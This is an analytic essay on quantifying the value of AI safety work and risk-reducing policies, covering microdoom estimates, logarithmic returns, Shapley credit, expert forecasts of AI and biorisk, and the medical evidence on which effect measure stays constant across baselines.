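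As Jurkovic states, a cut of 20 percentage points also requires a baseline risk above 20%. With a baseline of 10%, the logarithmic curve gives an impossible result, because it implies that the first 350 people have already removed 10.2 points, more than the entire risk. But many people who put the risk at 10% mean the risk with today's researchers. On this curve, their risk with no field at all would be 20.2%, and 100,000 people would lower it to 0.2%, just above zero.

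Entering the effect as a relative reduction avoids this. Suppose two people agree that the ideal field would halve the risk that would exist without it. If one puts that risk at 40%, the field removes 20 percentage points and an extra person averts 49 microdooms. If the other puts it at 2%, the field removes 1 percentage point and an extra person averts about 2.5.

### An average is not a marginal effect

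The third version assumes that the present 350 people together reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the reduction. The mean is then 286 microdooms averted per person, the median is 31, and the 90th percentile is 269. These percentiles fit a curve on which the most effective person accounts for about 3 of the 10 points.

The figure of 286 microdooms is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people, so it describes current staff and does not estimate what a newcomer would add. Under the logarithmic formula, the average for the first 350 people is 291 microdooms, about six times what the next person adds. This ratio rises as the field grows, because the average falls more slowly than the marginal effect. The ideal size of the field has no influence on the third version, which is a sign that it does not measure a marginal effect.

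Someone deciding whether to join or donate needs the marginal figure, so Rethink Priorities' newer model rates funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the work they support.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Much of the case for logarithmic returns comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who argued in essays from the mid-2010s that such returns follow from not knowing how hard a problem is.

Suppose solving a problem takes between 1,000 and 1,024,000 researcher-years. That range covers ten doublings, and the true figure is equally likely to lie in any of them. Raising total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a solution, and so does raising it from 512,000 to 1,024,000. Each time total effort doubles, the chance added by one more researcher-year halves, even though no single piece of work has become harder.

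A modeller can also use the argument to update the chance of success after failures. If five doublings have gone by without a solution, only five remain, so the next one has a 20% chance of success. This optimistic result assumes that a solution certainly exists. If there is a 50% chance that no amount of work would be enough, each doubling starts with a 5% chance of success, and after five failures the next has a 6.7% chance.

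A field with many separate projects can also have logarithmic returns if people do the best projects first and the nth best is worth 1/n as much as the best. This is a strong assumption because it requires both a particular distribution of project values and funders who can recognise the good projects.

Neither argument supports the curve outside a limited range. The effort in the example achieves nothing below 1,000 researcher-years, but Jurkovic's curve starts at zero people and credits the first person with 1.2 percentage points, or 12,000 microdooms. A logarithm also never levels off, so the modeller has to stop it somewhere. If the problem needs a large coordinated team, the S-shaped curve in Cook and Corlouer's model may be a better guide. The theory also concerns the total work done before dangerous AI arrives, while Jurkovic counts people. The two measures give the same answer if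 a newcomer works as many years as everyone else, but someone who joins in the last few years adds less.

Cotton-Barratt and a colleague turned the idea into a small online calculator for people considering AI safety research. The user enters the total risk from AI, the share of bad outcomes that doubling the research community would avert, and the community's eventual size. If the risk is 10%, doubling the community would avert a tenth of bad outcomes, and the community eventually has 10,000 people, then one more person averts roughly 1.5 microdooms.

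Career estimates published in 2026 use the same structure with more factors: the number of working years left before AGI arrives, a beginner's output compared with an average researcher's, and the chance that no equally good applicant would have taken the job. A short timeline reduces the newcomer's working years, but it also reduces everyone else's, so the newcomer's share of the total work may hardly change. The replacement factor is also easy to misuse. If the rejected applicant finds another job in AI safety, the field has still grown by one person, so the modeller should not discount the newcomer's contribution much.

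These estimates assume that each doubling removes a fixed share of the risk, so they use the same constant-elasticity curve as the economic models. A 5% cut per doubling is an elasticity of about 0.07, and a 10% cut is about 0.15. Both figures are in use, but nobody has measured either, and choosing the larger one doubles the estimated value of a career.

### Dividing the credit

Counterfactual estimates for separate projects may not add up to their joint effect, for example when two projects could each remove the same 4 points of risk.

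| | Either project is enough | Both projects are needed | Either is enough, but each works only half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points removed by A alone | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Points removed by A and B together | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| What A adds if B goes ahead | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| The same for A and B, summed | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Shapley value of each | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

If either project alone is enough to remove the 4 points, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the other would have removed them anyway. The impacts then add up to zero, although the projects removed 4 points. If both projects are needed, each has a counterfactual impact of 4 points, and the impacts add up to 8.

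The *Shapley value*, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, always divides the total exactly among the projects. It supposes that the projects join one at a time, and each project's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order. If either project alone is enough, A adds 4 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its share is 2.

Suppose two research groups could each find a safety method, and a regulator has to make companies use it. Removing the 4 points requires the regulator and at least one of the groups. If the others go ahead, the regulator's counterfactual impact is 4 points and each group's is zero. These happen to add up to the right total, but they make the research look worthless. The Shapley values are about 2.7 points for the regulator and 0.7 for each group.

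If 350 researchers are all equally good, each one's Shapley value is the field's total effect divided by 350. An average like Jurkovic's 286 is therefore a reasonable way to share credit for what the field has done, but it greatly overstates what the next researcher would add.

A funder who uses Shapley values to decide what to fund can waste money. Suppose each project in the last column of the table costs as much as 1.2 points of risk reduction are worth. A's Shapley value of 1.5 makes it look worth funding, but A adds only 1 point if B is going ahead anyway. Funding both projects yields a net gain of 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for funding only one.

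Counterfactual reasoning leads to a different mistake when several funders use it without talking to each other. If either project is enough and each funder assumes that the other will pay, both estimate their own impact as zero and withdraw, and nobody removes the 4 points. Each funder needs an accurate forecast of what the other will do, and asking them will often give a better one than a model. The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a participant. Adding a third project that would also be enough lowers each share from 2 points to 1.3.

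### A package of government measures

Shulman and Thornley directly estimate that a whole programme would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and they value that cut by counting the American lives it would save. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Fewer than 9 billion people are alive, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9, and the programme lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years gives $646 billion, which they compare with a cost of at most $400 billion.

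The analysis uses cautious values at nearly every step. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and the 0.5-point cut that its authors consider more realistic, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

This calculation gives the effect in percentage points, so it does not depend on the baseline risk. The baseline matters once somebody disagrees about the size of the risk. A cut of 0.1 points is 5.4% of the 1.85% risk that Shulman and Thornley derive for the decade. If the package would remove 5.4% of whatever the risk is, its benefits exceed its costs only when the decade's risk is above about 1.15%. If it would remove 27%, which corresponds to a cut of 0.5 points, the threshold is about 0.23%. Shulman and Thornley write that their argument often needs only for the risks to exceed some low value. Both thresholds are low, but a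 sceptic could reasonably believe that the risk is below 1.15%.

The 0.1 points also cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and most of the money goes to pandemics. The measures they list add up to about $320 billion:

- $176 billion for biodefence
- $122 billion for a network that would monitor water and wastewater for new pathogens
- up to $10 billion for nuclear risk
- up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance
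- less than $1 billion for enforcing the treaty against biological weapons

A package can pass the test even if part of it would fail. If the monitoring network provided a tenth of the 0.1-point cut, its benefit would be about $65 billion, roughly half its cost. Shulman and Thornley note that the best measures in the package have better benefit-cost ratios than the package as a whole, which implies that others have worse ones.

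By the same arithmetic, AI safety spending needs to reduce risk only slightly to justify its cost. A benefit of $646 billion for a cut of 0.1 percentage points is about $650 million for each one-in-a-million cut in risk, so $10 billion of spending pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by 0.0016 points, or about 16 such cuts. Shulman and Thornley do not estimate how much the AI spending would lower risk on its own. They can check the reasoning against history for pandemics, but AI has no comparable record. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so a cut of 0.2 points in the yearly risk of a similar pandemic is worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

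These estimates include only American lives, which leaves out most of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The United States would lose by paying for it alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

### Karnofsky's objection

Jurkovic converts microdooms into money using a figure from the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose top charities save a life for roughly $5,000. Averting one microdoom saves about 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive in expectation, so it is worth about $40 million. A career in AI safety that averts 49 microdooms would be worth nearly $2 billion. If the career costs funders $5 million, the money does about 400 times as much good as it would at GiveWell's top charities.

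Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, argued against taking such estimates at face value in a 2011 essay, *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*. He said a donor should combine an estimate with a *prior*, the donor's earlier view of how good charities tend to be, and give less weight to whichever is less reliable. In his experience at GiveWell, the longer staff examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they found.

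It is easiest to see the size of the adjustment by counting in powers of ten. Suppose the prior is centred on GiveWell's top charities (a generous choice), and let x be the number of powers of ten by which the estimate exceeds them. Then

adjusted x = x × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the prior, a measure of how widely charities differ, and E is the variance of the error in the estimate. The 400-fold advantage is 2.6 powers of ten. Suppose the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is one power of ten for the prior and two for the error. The adjusted advantage is then 0.52 powers of ten, or about 3 times.

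Karnofsky's adjustment can reverse the ranking of two options and so change which one a donor chooses. With the same prior, an estimate of 1,000 times the benchmark with an error of two powers of ten shrinks to 4 times the benchmark, while an estimate of 100 times with an error of half a power of ten shrinks only to 40 times.

A defender of the estimates can reply that the prior is also a guess. A career in AI safety comes out at 1.4 times the benchmark if the prior's standard deviation is half a power of ten, and at 20 times if it is two powers of ten. GiveWell's experience with malaria nets and vitamin supplements is little evidence of how widely the value of work on extinction risk varies. These results are also medians, whereas an expected-value calculation needs the mean. The mean depends on how much probability the prior assigns to extremely good opportunities, and ordinary charities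 provide almost no evidence about that.

The objection is weaker for choices within AI safety. If two projects' estimates are equally unreliable, the adjustment shrinks both and leaves their order unchanged. Counting in microdooms also helps, because two funders can compare projects without agreeing on how many people will ever live. They still have to agree on how long the danger lasts, since cutting this decade's risk averts far fewer microdooms if later centuries are just as dangerous.

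GiveWell describes cost-effectiveness as the most important single input to its decisions but does not decide on it alone. Rethink Priorities presents its model's results as evidence to weigh alongside other evidence. Adjusting an estimate towards a prior in powers of ten assumes that the project does some good, because that scale cannot represent a project that raises the risk. A donor who thinks safety research might speed up dangerous AI has to estimate the chance of harm separately before making the adjustment.

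## Expert forecasts of risk with and without a policy

Most estimates for careers and grants rest on one author's guesses. A modeller can instead ask a panel of experts how likely a catastrophe is if things carry on as they are and if governments or companies adopt a policy, and take the difference as the policy's effect. The modeller can decide later how to express that effect, because the two probabilities are enough to calculate a relative reduction, a percentage-point cut or an odds ratio. But the experts have to imagine a world with the policy, and the difference depends on what else they imagine about that world.

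### Twenty-four risks in two scenarios

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts on AI risk the two questions. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

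For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The top level of harm, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm of similar size, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks. The last column is calculated from the rounded figures.

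| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Cut in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | about 45% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | about 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | about 39% |
| AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% | 8 | about 47% |
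| Competition that leads developers to rush | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | about 59% |

Under business as usual, experts forecast at least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of 24 risks. With mitigations, five were still above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

The largest cuts in points were for risks with high baselines. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible explanations: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or high estimates may have more room to fall. They say their design can't separate these. The relative reductions help a little, since concentration of power started higher than competition but fell by a smaller proportion, which having more room to fall can't explain. But only 80 experts rated concentration of power and 68 rated competition, and the confidence intervals for the two baselines overlap almost entirely, so the difference may be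 noise.

Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short because they worried that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on a number they couldn't interpret. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies. If one expert had a strict licensing law in mind and another had voluntary guidelines, the average of their forecasts doesn't give the effect of either policy. The panel also gave no view on which measures would work or what they would cost, so a government can't use the 10 points to decide whether to pass a particular law.

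The measured cut in catastrophic risk also depends on the threshold for "catastrophic". If a policy made every loss a fifth smaller, a loss of $120 billion would fall to $96 billion and count as a catastrophe prevented, but a loss of $10 trillion would fall to $8 trillion and still count as a catastrophe. One expert on discrimination gave a 30% chance of "severe" harm and no chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and lowered the 30% to 20% with mitigations. This expert expects the mitigations to do some good, but the forecast adds nothing to the measured cut.

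The reductions for the separate risks can't be added up because some risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone design a biological weapon belongs in both of the first two rows. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask for the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes happens. If each risk has a 5% chance even with mitigations and the risks are independent, that chance is 71%. If the risks all tend to happen together, it could be as low as 12%, the highest figure for any single risk.

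### The risk of a man-made epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) used much more specific conditions in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They then asked how that chance would change if large language models, the technology behind chatbots, reached certain abilities, and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

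The median expert forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if two safeguards were added to that scenario. AI companies would keep their most advanced models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and major economies would require firms that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

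The safeguards therefore remove 0.85 percentage points, which is 68% of the whole risk. Of the 0.95 points that AI adds to the 0.3%, they remove 89%. (The study's abstract gives the 0.4% just after a figure of 1.5%, which belongs to a different scenario, as the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study makes clear. Subtracting one from the other would overstate the cut by about 30%.)

The 68% cut in total risk and the 89% cut in added risk describe the same forecasts, but they give different results when applied to a different level of risk. Suppose AI adds only 0.2 percentage points to the experts' 0.3% baseline, for a total risk of 0.5%. Removing 68% of the total leaves 0.16%, which is below the baseline. Removing 89% of the added risk leaves 0.32%. The safeguards therefore reduce risk by 0.34 points in the first calculation and 0.18 in the second.

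The second reading looks more sensible, since a safeguard on AI can't stop an attacker who doesn't use AI. Screening DNA orders can, however. If it removed a third of the original 0.3%, the 0.4% that remains with all the safeguards in place would be 0.2 points of ordinary risk and 0.2 points of AI risk, and the safeguards would be removing 79% of the risk AI adds. To apply the result to another baseline, a modeller needs to know how each safeguard affects attackers who use AI and those who don't.

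The 0.3% is the experts' overall forecast for 2028, so it includes some chance that AI gains these abilities by then and is slightly higher than the risk without AI. If an expert put that chance at 10%, the 1.25% risk would contribute 0.125 points to the forecast, which implies a risk of about 0.19% if AI doesn't gain the abilities. On these assumptions, AI adds 1.06 points and the safeguards remove 80% of that.

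All of these calculations subtract one median from another, which can be misleading. Suppose three experts put the risk without safeguards at 0.5%, 1.25% and 5%, and the risk with them at 0.4%, 1.0% and 0.1%. The medians fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the study, but two of the three experts think the safeguards remove only a fifth of the risk. The Delphi study avoids this problem because it reports averages, and the difference between two averages equals the average of the experts' individual differences.

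### Learning that a policy exists

A policymaker wants to know what would happen if a government imposed a treaty on the world as it is. An expert asked for "the risk if there is a treaty" may instead estimate how dangerous worlds with a treaty tend to be. The two answers can differ when the conditions that lead to a treaty also affect the risk.

Imagine 1,000 possible worlds, half with careful governments and half with careless ones. Without a treaty, the risk of catastrophe is 4% in the careful worlds and 16% in the careless ones. A treaty cuts the risk by a quarter in both, to 3% and 12%. Governments sign it in 400 of the 500 careful worlds and 100 of the 500 careless ones.

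- In the 500 worlds with a treaty, 12 careful and 12 careless worlds end in catastrophe, a risk of 4.8%.
- In the 500 worlds without one, 4 careful and 64 careless worlds do, a risk of 13.6%.

Imposing the treaty everywhere would cut the risk by 25%, from 10% to 7.5%. An expert's correct forecasts of the risk with and without the treaty seem to show a larger cut, of 65%, because careful governments are more likely to sign and would be safer anyway.

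Alarm biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose instead that, without a treaty, the risk is 4% in 500 worlds with a mild problem and 16% in 500 worlds with a severe one. Suppose also that governments sign mostly when they are frightened, in 100 of the mild worlds and 400 of the severe ones. The average risk is then 10.2% in worlds with a treaty and 6.4% in worlds without, so the treaty looks harmful even though it cuts the risk by a quarter in every world that has one.

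The Delphi study probably has the first problem to some degree. Its business-as-usual and mitigation scenarios differ in what governments and organisations do, and an expert may well infer that a world in which they make sensible efforts also has more competent governments or less rivalry. This is clearest for competition, where the risk is that developers rush. The mitigation scenario assumes that organisations take care, which already rules out part of that risk. This may be why competition has the largest relative reduction in the table.

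Forecasts that depend on a test result have the same difficulty. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters about a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. The forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit. That result would be evidence of how capable AI has become in general, rather than a cause of outbreaks. A safeguard that made the tested model useless to the participants therefore wouldn't necessarily halve the risk, because attackers could turn to another model.

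A modeller can reduce the problem by specifying that the policy was adopted for a reason that gives the expert no information about the world, such as the chance result of a close vote. The modeller can also ask for the policy's effect separately in careful and careless worlds, which shows how the size of a risk correlates with how easily it can be reduced. The problem is also smaller if the expert already knows everything that would lead a government to adopt the policy, because its adoption then gives the expert no new information.

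### Baselines that already contain a response

An expert's overall forecast of risk already includes the effect of any response the expert expects. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 10% without a treaty and 5% with one, and that there is a 60% chance of a treaty. Their overall forecast is 7%. A modeller who takes the 7% as the baseline and applies the treaty's 50% reduction counts the treaty twice and gets 3.5%, which is below the 5% the expert would forecast if the treaty were certain.

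Making the treaty certain lowers this expert's risk from 7% to 5%, a reduction of 29%. In general, if a policy removes a share f of the risk and has a chance q of happening anyway, guaranteeing it removes

f × (1 − q) / (1 − q × f)

of the forecast risk. If the treaty were 90% likely, guaranteeing it would remove only 9%.

Saeri and colleagues avoid this by defining business as usual as a world with no further measures, which is a hypothetical and perhaps unlikely scenario. If there is a 50% chance that governments and companies will make the pragmatic efforts anyway, the forecast for dangerous capabilities is about 17%, and a campaign that made those efforts certain would lower it by about 5 percentage points instead of 10.

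The baseline was also unclear to at least one expert, who asked whether the harm from AI systems that work better for some groups than others was absolute or relative to a world without AI. The expert's example was a formula that overestimates kidney function for some patients, who then miss out on transplants. The alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance might not cover. The formula looks much worse compared with a world where they get the test than with one where they get nothing.

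A reader of an essay on AI forecasts took this doubt further, arguing that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless for policy because AI has no natural baseline. For asteroids, the baseline is what happens if nobody does anything. But without human activity there is no AI, and companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want controllable products. The reader's conclusion goes too far, because a policymaker can compare two worlds that differ only in the policy, and neither has to be free of precautions. Somebody still has to describe both worlds, including what companies would do for commercial reasons.

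### What a bundle hides

In the biological study, the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is the combined effect of both safeguards, so it does not show the effect of each one.

| If screening DNA orders alone lowers the risk to | Screening alone removes | Adding the AI safeguards removes a further |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.25 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.7% | 0.55 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.45% | 0.8 points | 0.05 points |

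A government would want to know which row is right if it could introduce only screening, or if it already had screening and was deciding whether to restrict AI companies as well. The middle row is close to what the multiplying rule gives if each safeguard alone would remove 43% of the risk.

The safeguard on AI companies combines protection against jailbreaks with a ban on publishing advanced models, and each measure probably depends on the other. Protection against jailbreaks achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable model and strip out its refusals, and keeping models private achieves little if anyone can jailbreak them. The estimated effect of either measure on its own might be close to zero. The measures also burden different people, because the ban affects everyone who builds products or does research with open models.

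To separate the effects of two measures, the modeller has to ask for four forecasts: with neither measure, with each alone, and with both. Ten measures have 1,024 combinations, so in practice the modeller asks about the few most likely combinations, or about each measure given that the others are in place. The marginal effects from the second approach, like counterfactual credit, don't necessarily add up to the effect of the whole package.

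### Asking for the pieces

A modeller can ask experts to estimate the inputs to a risk model rather than the whole risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose such a procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and developed it on AI-assisted cyberattacks. They choose a set of typical attacks and break the risk from each into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They estimate what each quantity would be without AI, relying heavily on historical records.

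The model then represents AI capability through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For about five tasks of increasing difficulty, the experts estimate what value a quantity would take if that task were the hardest the AI could reliably solve. Their estimates form a table that converts a test score into, for example, the probability that a criminal group can write working malware. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates, taking all the values in each draw from one expert. This keeps a pessimist's inputs together, whereas the Analytica model draws each input independently.

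Murray and colleagues write that one use of such models is to compare mitigations. The models represent a mitigation as a change to one or more of their quantities. In an invented example, each successful attack does $2 million of damage.

| | No AI | AI | AI, with a safeguard against writing malware | AI, with monitoring that shuts out the extra attackers and attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 150 | 100 |
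| Attempts each per year | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Chance an attempt succeeds | 6% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Damage per year | $60 million | $240 million | $192 million | $100 million |

The malware safeguard removes 20% of all the damage and 27% of the damage that AI adds. Monitoring removes 58% and 78% respectively, because in this example AI does most of its harm by increasing the number of attacks. A panel asked only for the total might have missed this.

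A modeller could use the table of scores to estimate a safeguard's effect without consulting the experts again, by rerunning the benchmark with the safeguard switched on and looking up the quantities for the lower score. This treats an AI that refuses to help as if it were a weaker AI, but an attacker who gets past the refusals has the full capability. If 30% of attackers get past them, the modeller should average the two rows of the table, with a weight of 30% on the row for the original score and 70% on the row for the lower one.

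Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although more people will probably try if attacks work more often. That link makes safeguards more valuable. If the malware safeguard also led a tenth of the attackers to give up, the damage would fall by 28% instead of 20%, to $173 million.

The procedure takes up to a month of part-time work from scarce experts for each type of attack, so the researchers also test language models as substitutes. They sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had secretly falsified, and he objected to all three. The procedure suits cybercrime better than extinction because cybercrime has a historical record to start from. For a scenario in which humans lose control of AI, the researchers note that there is no comparable baseline without AI. AI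 then adds all of the risk, so the two percentages that differed in the biological study become the same.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such forecasts at all when the outcome is human extinction. They say that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a probability can provide that justification only if it has a basis. Past cases can't serve as the basis, because nothing like AI-caused extinction has happened. There is also no theory for calculating the risk, as there is for asteroids, where physics and thousands of small impacts allow a calculation. The remaining option is personal judgment, which they dismiss as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

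The main evidence on expert forecasts of AI risk is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%.

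Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions doesn't settle who is right, because it can't show whether they exaggerate the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster has the better logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy.

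That number is so large partly because they have the two people forecast different events, so luck in the events outweighs the small difference in skill. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 questions are enough if both people forecast the same events, and about 1,000 are enough if the comparison uses only events to which the second forecaster gives the minimum of 1%. That is still a lot of questions, but the exaggeration can be detected, contrary to their claim. They are still right that someone who is good at forecasting rare bankruptcies or floods may have no special skill with AI.

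They also expect the errors to be biased upwards, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Saeri and colleagues accept a version of this about their own panel, noting that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude".

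An error of this kind distorts the absolute reduction in risk but not the relative reduction. If the experts overstate the risk from dangerous capabilities tenfold in both scenarios, a forecast reduction of 10 percentage points should be 1 point. Policymakers need the absolute reduction to weigh a policy's benefits against its costs.

How much the gap between the expert and forecaster estimates matters depends on the price of the policy. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. That is 0.3 percentage points for the median AI expert in the tournament and 0.038 for the median forecaster. At Shulman and Thornley's value of $646 billion per 0.1 points, the policy is worth about $1.9 trillion on the expert's estimate and $245 billion on the forecaster's. These values are approximate because Shulman and Thornley's figure is for risk over a decade. Both would approve the policy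 at $50 billion, but only the expert would approve it at $1 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as they also claim, likely to increase the risk. The reader added that governments should equally want policies that help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered in a footnote that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit people's freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, and it applies to a ban on publishing models, but it is a much weaker argument against paying for safety research, which restricts nobody.

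It is hard to judge a risk without at least implying a number. When the head of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist with a 15% estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%. A government that declines to act on a risk also behaves as if the risk, or the effect of acting, were below some level. An explicit estimate at least lets other people dispute it.

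The objection is weaker for harms that happen more often. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage and none appears, its makers have to revise it. Biological risk is an intermediate case. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the existing research as early-stage and often speculative, and forecasts since then have had mixed results. Most participants surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected that language models would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. The experts had estimated an epidemic risk of 1.5% if this happened, so they now had to raise their 0.3% estimate or decide that the test mattered less than they had thought.

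In the laboratory trial, the forecasters with strong records predicted the result more accurately than the specialists in virology and biosecurity. After seeing the result, most participants lowered their forecasts of an outbreak slightly, and the forecasts moved closer together.

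## Trials and accident records

An analyst who applies a forecast effect to a different baseline risk has to assume that some measure of the effect stays the same. Nobody can check this assumption for AI catastrophe, but medical researchers can check it for drugs by testing the same treatment on groups of patients with different risks. A *meta-analysis* combines the trials of one treatment, so a large collection of meta-analyses shows which measure usually varies least.

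### Points against ratios

Furukawa, Guyatt and Griffith (2002), in *Can we individualize the 'number needed to treat'?*, took 55 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library and compared each trial with the combined result of the others, making 1,843 comparisons for each measure of effect. With the odds ratio, the two results did not differ significantly in at least 82% of comparisons, even when baseline risks were far apart. The risk ratio (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) did about as well, provided the analysis allowed the true effect to vary between trials. For the difference in risk in percentage points, the figure was 54–65%. A constant measure would score about 95%, so the ratios vary too. Small trials also raise the score of every measure, because their results rarely differ significantly from the combined result.

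Deeks (2002), in *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis*, reached the same ranking from 551 systematic reviews and found no average difference between the risk ratio and the odds ratio. In a second sample of 114 meta-analyses, preventive treatments reduced risk by the most percentage points in the trials with the highest baseline risk, as a constant relative reduction would. Deeks also found that the risk ratio for the bad outcome and the risk ratio for the good outcome give the most divergent predictions of all the measures, so it matters whether a model applies a ratio to catastrophe or to survival. For prevention, the evidence favours the ratio for the bad outcome, which here is catastrophe.

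The largest comparison, *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022), calculated how much of the variation between trials exceeded what chance would produce in 64,929 Cochrane meta-analyses. Its preferred method found no excess variation in about 44% of them when effects were measured in points, and in about 50% when either ratio was used. Points varied noticeably more than the ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses and noticeably less in 10–15%. Zhao and colleagues offer this only as supporting evidence. Their measure is imprecise when there are few trials, and critics had already argued that the standard test detects variation in points more readily than variation in odds ratios.

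As a default, then, someone who lowers the baseline should lower the cut in points as well, including Shulman and Thornley's 0.1 points.

### The dispute over the odds ratio

The medical evidence is much less clear on whether to hold the relative reduction or the odds ratio constant. *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research* (Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues, 2020) argued that researchers should stop using the risk ratio in trials. In its worked example, smoking has an odds ratio of 2.42 for lung cancer. If that odds ratio stays fixed, the risk ratio falls from 2.24 when a tenth of the population has the disease to 1.11 when nine tenths do. Doi and colleagues also calculated both measures for 140,620 trials from 14,960 Cochrane meta-analyses. The odds ratio had no association with how common the outcome was, while the risk ratio moved towards 1 as the outcome became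 more common.

If the risk ratio is fixed instead, the odds ratio changes with the baseline risk, so the worked example shows only that the two can't both be constant. The 140,620 trials don't show which, if either, is constant, because Doi and colleagues analysed them together regardless of treatment. A doctor wants to know whether the effect of one drug changes with the patient's risk, and it could do so for every drug even if there is no trend across thousands of different drugs.

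Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Odds Ratio “portable” in meta-analysis?*, examined 40,243 meta-analyses separately. In most of them, the odds ratio tended to be higher in trials with a lower baseline risk. For a treatment meant to prevent a bad outcome, a higher odds ratio means a weaker effect, so low-risk patients would benefit less even in relative terms.

Part of this pattern could be an artefact. Suppose 10 of 100 people given a useless drug fall ill, and the true risk in a comparison group of 100 is also 10%. If by luck only 7 people in the comparison group fall ill, the baseline looks low and the odds ratio is 1.48. If 13 do, the baseline looks high and the odds ratio is 0.74. Xiao and colleagues recommend a model that estimates the baseline and the effect together, which is the right remedy, though it needs more data than a simple correlation.

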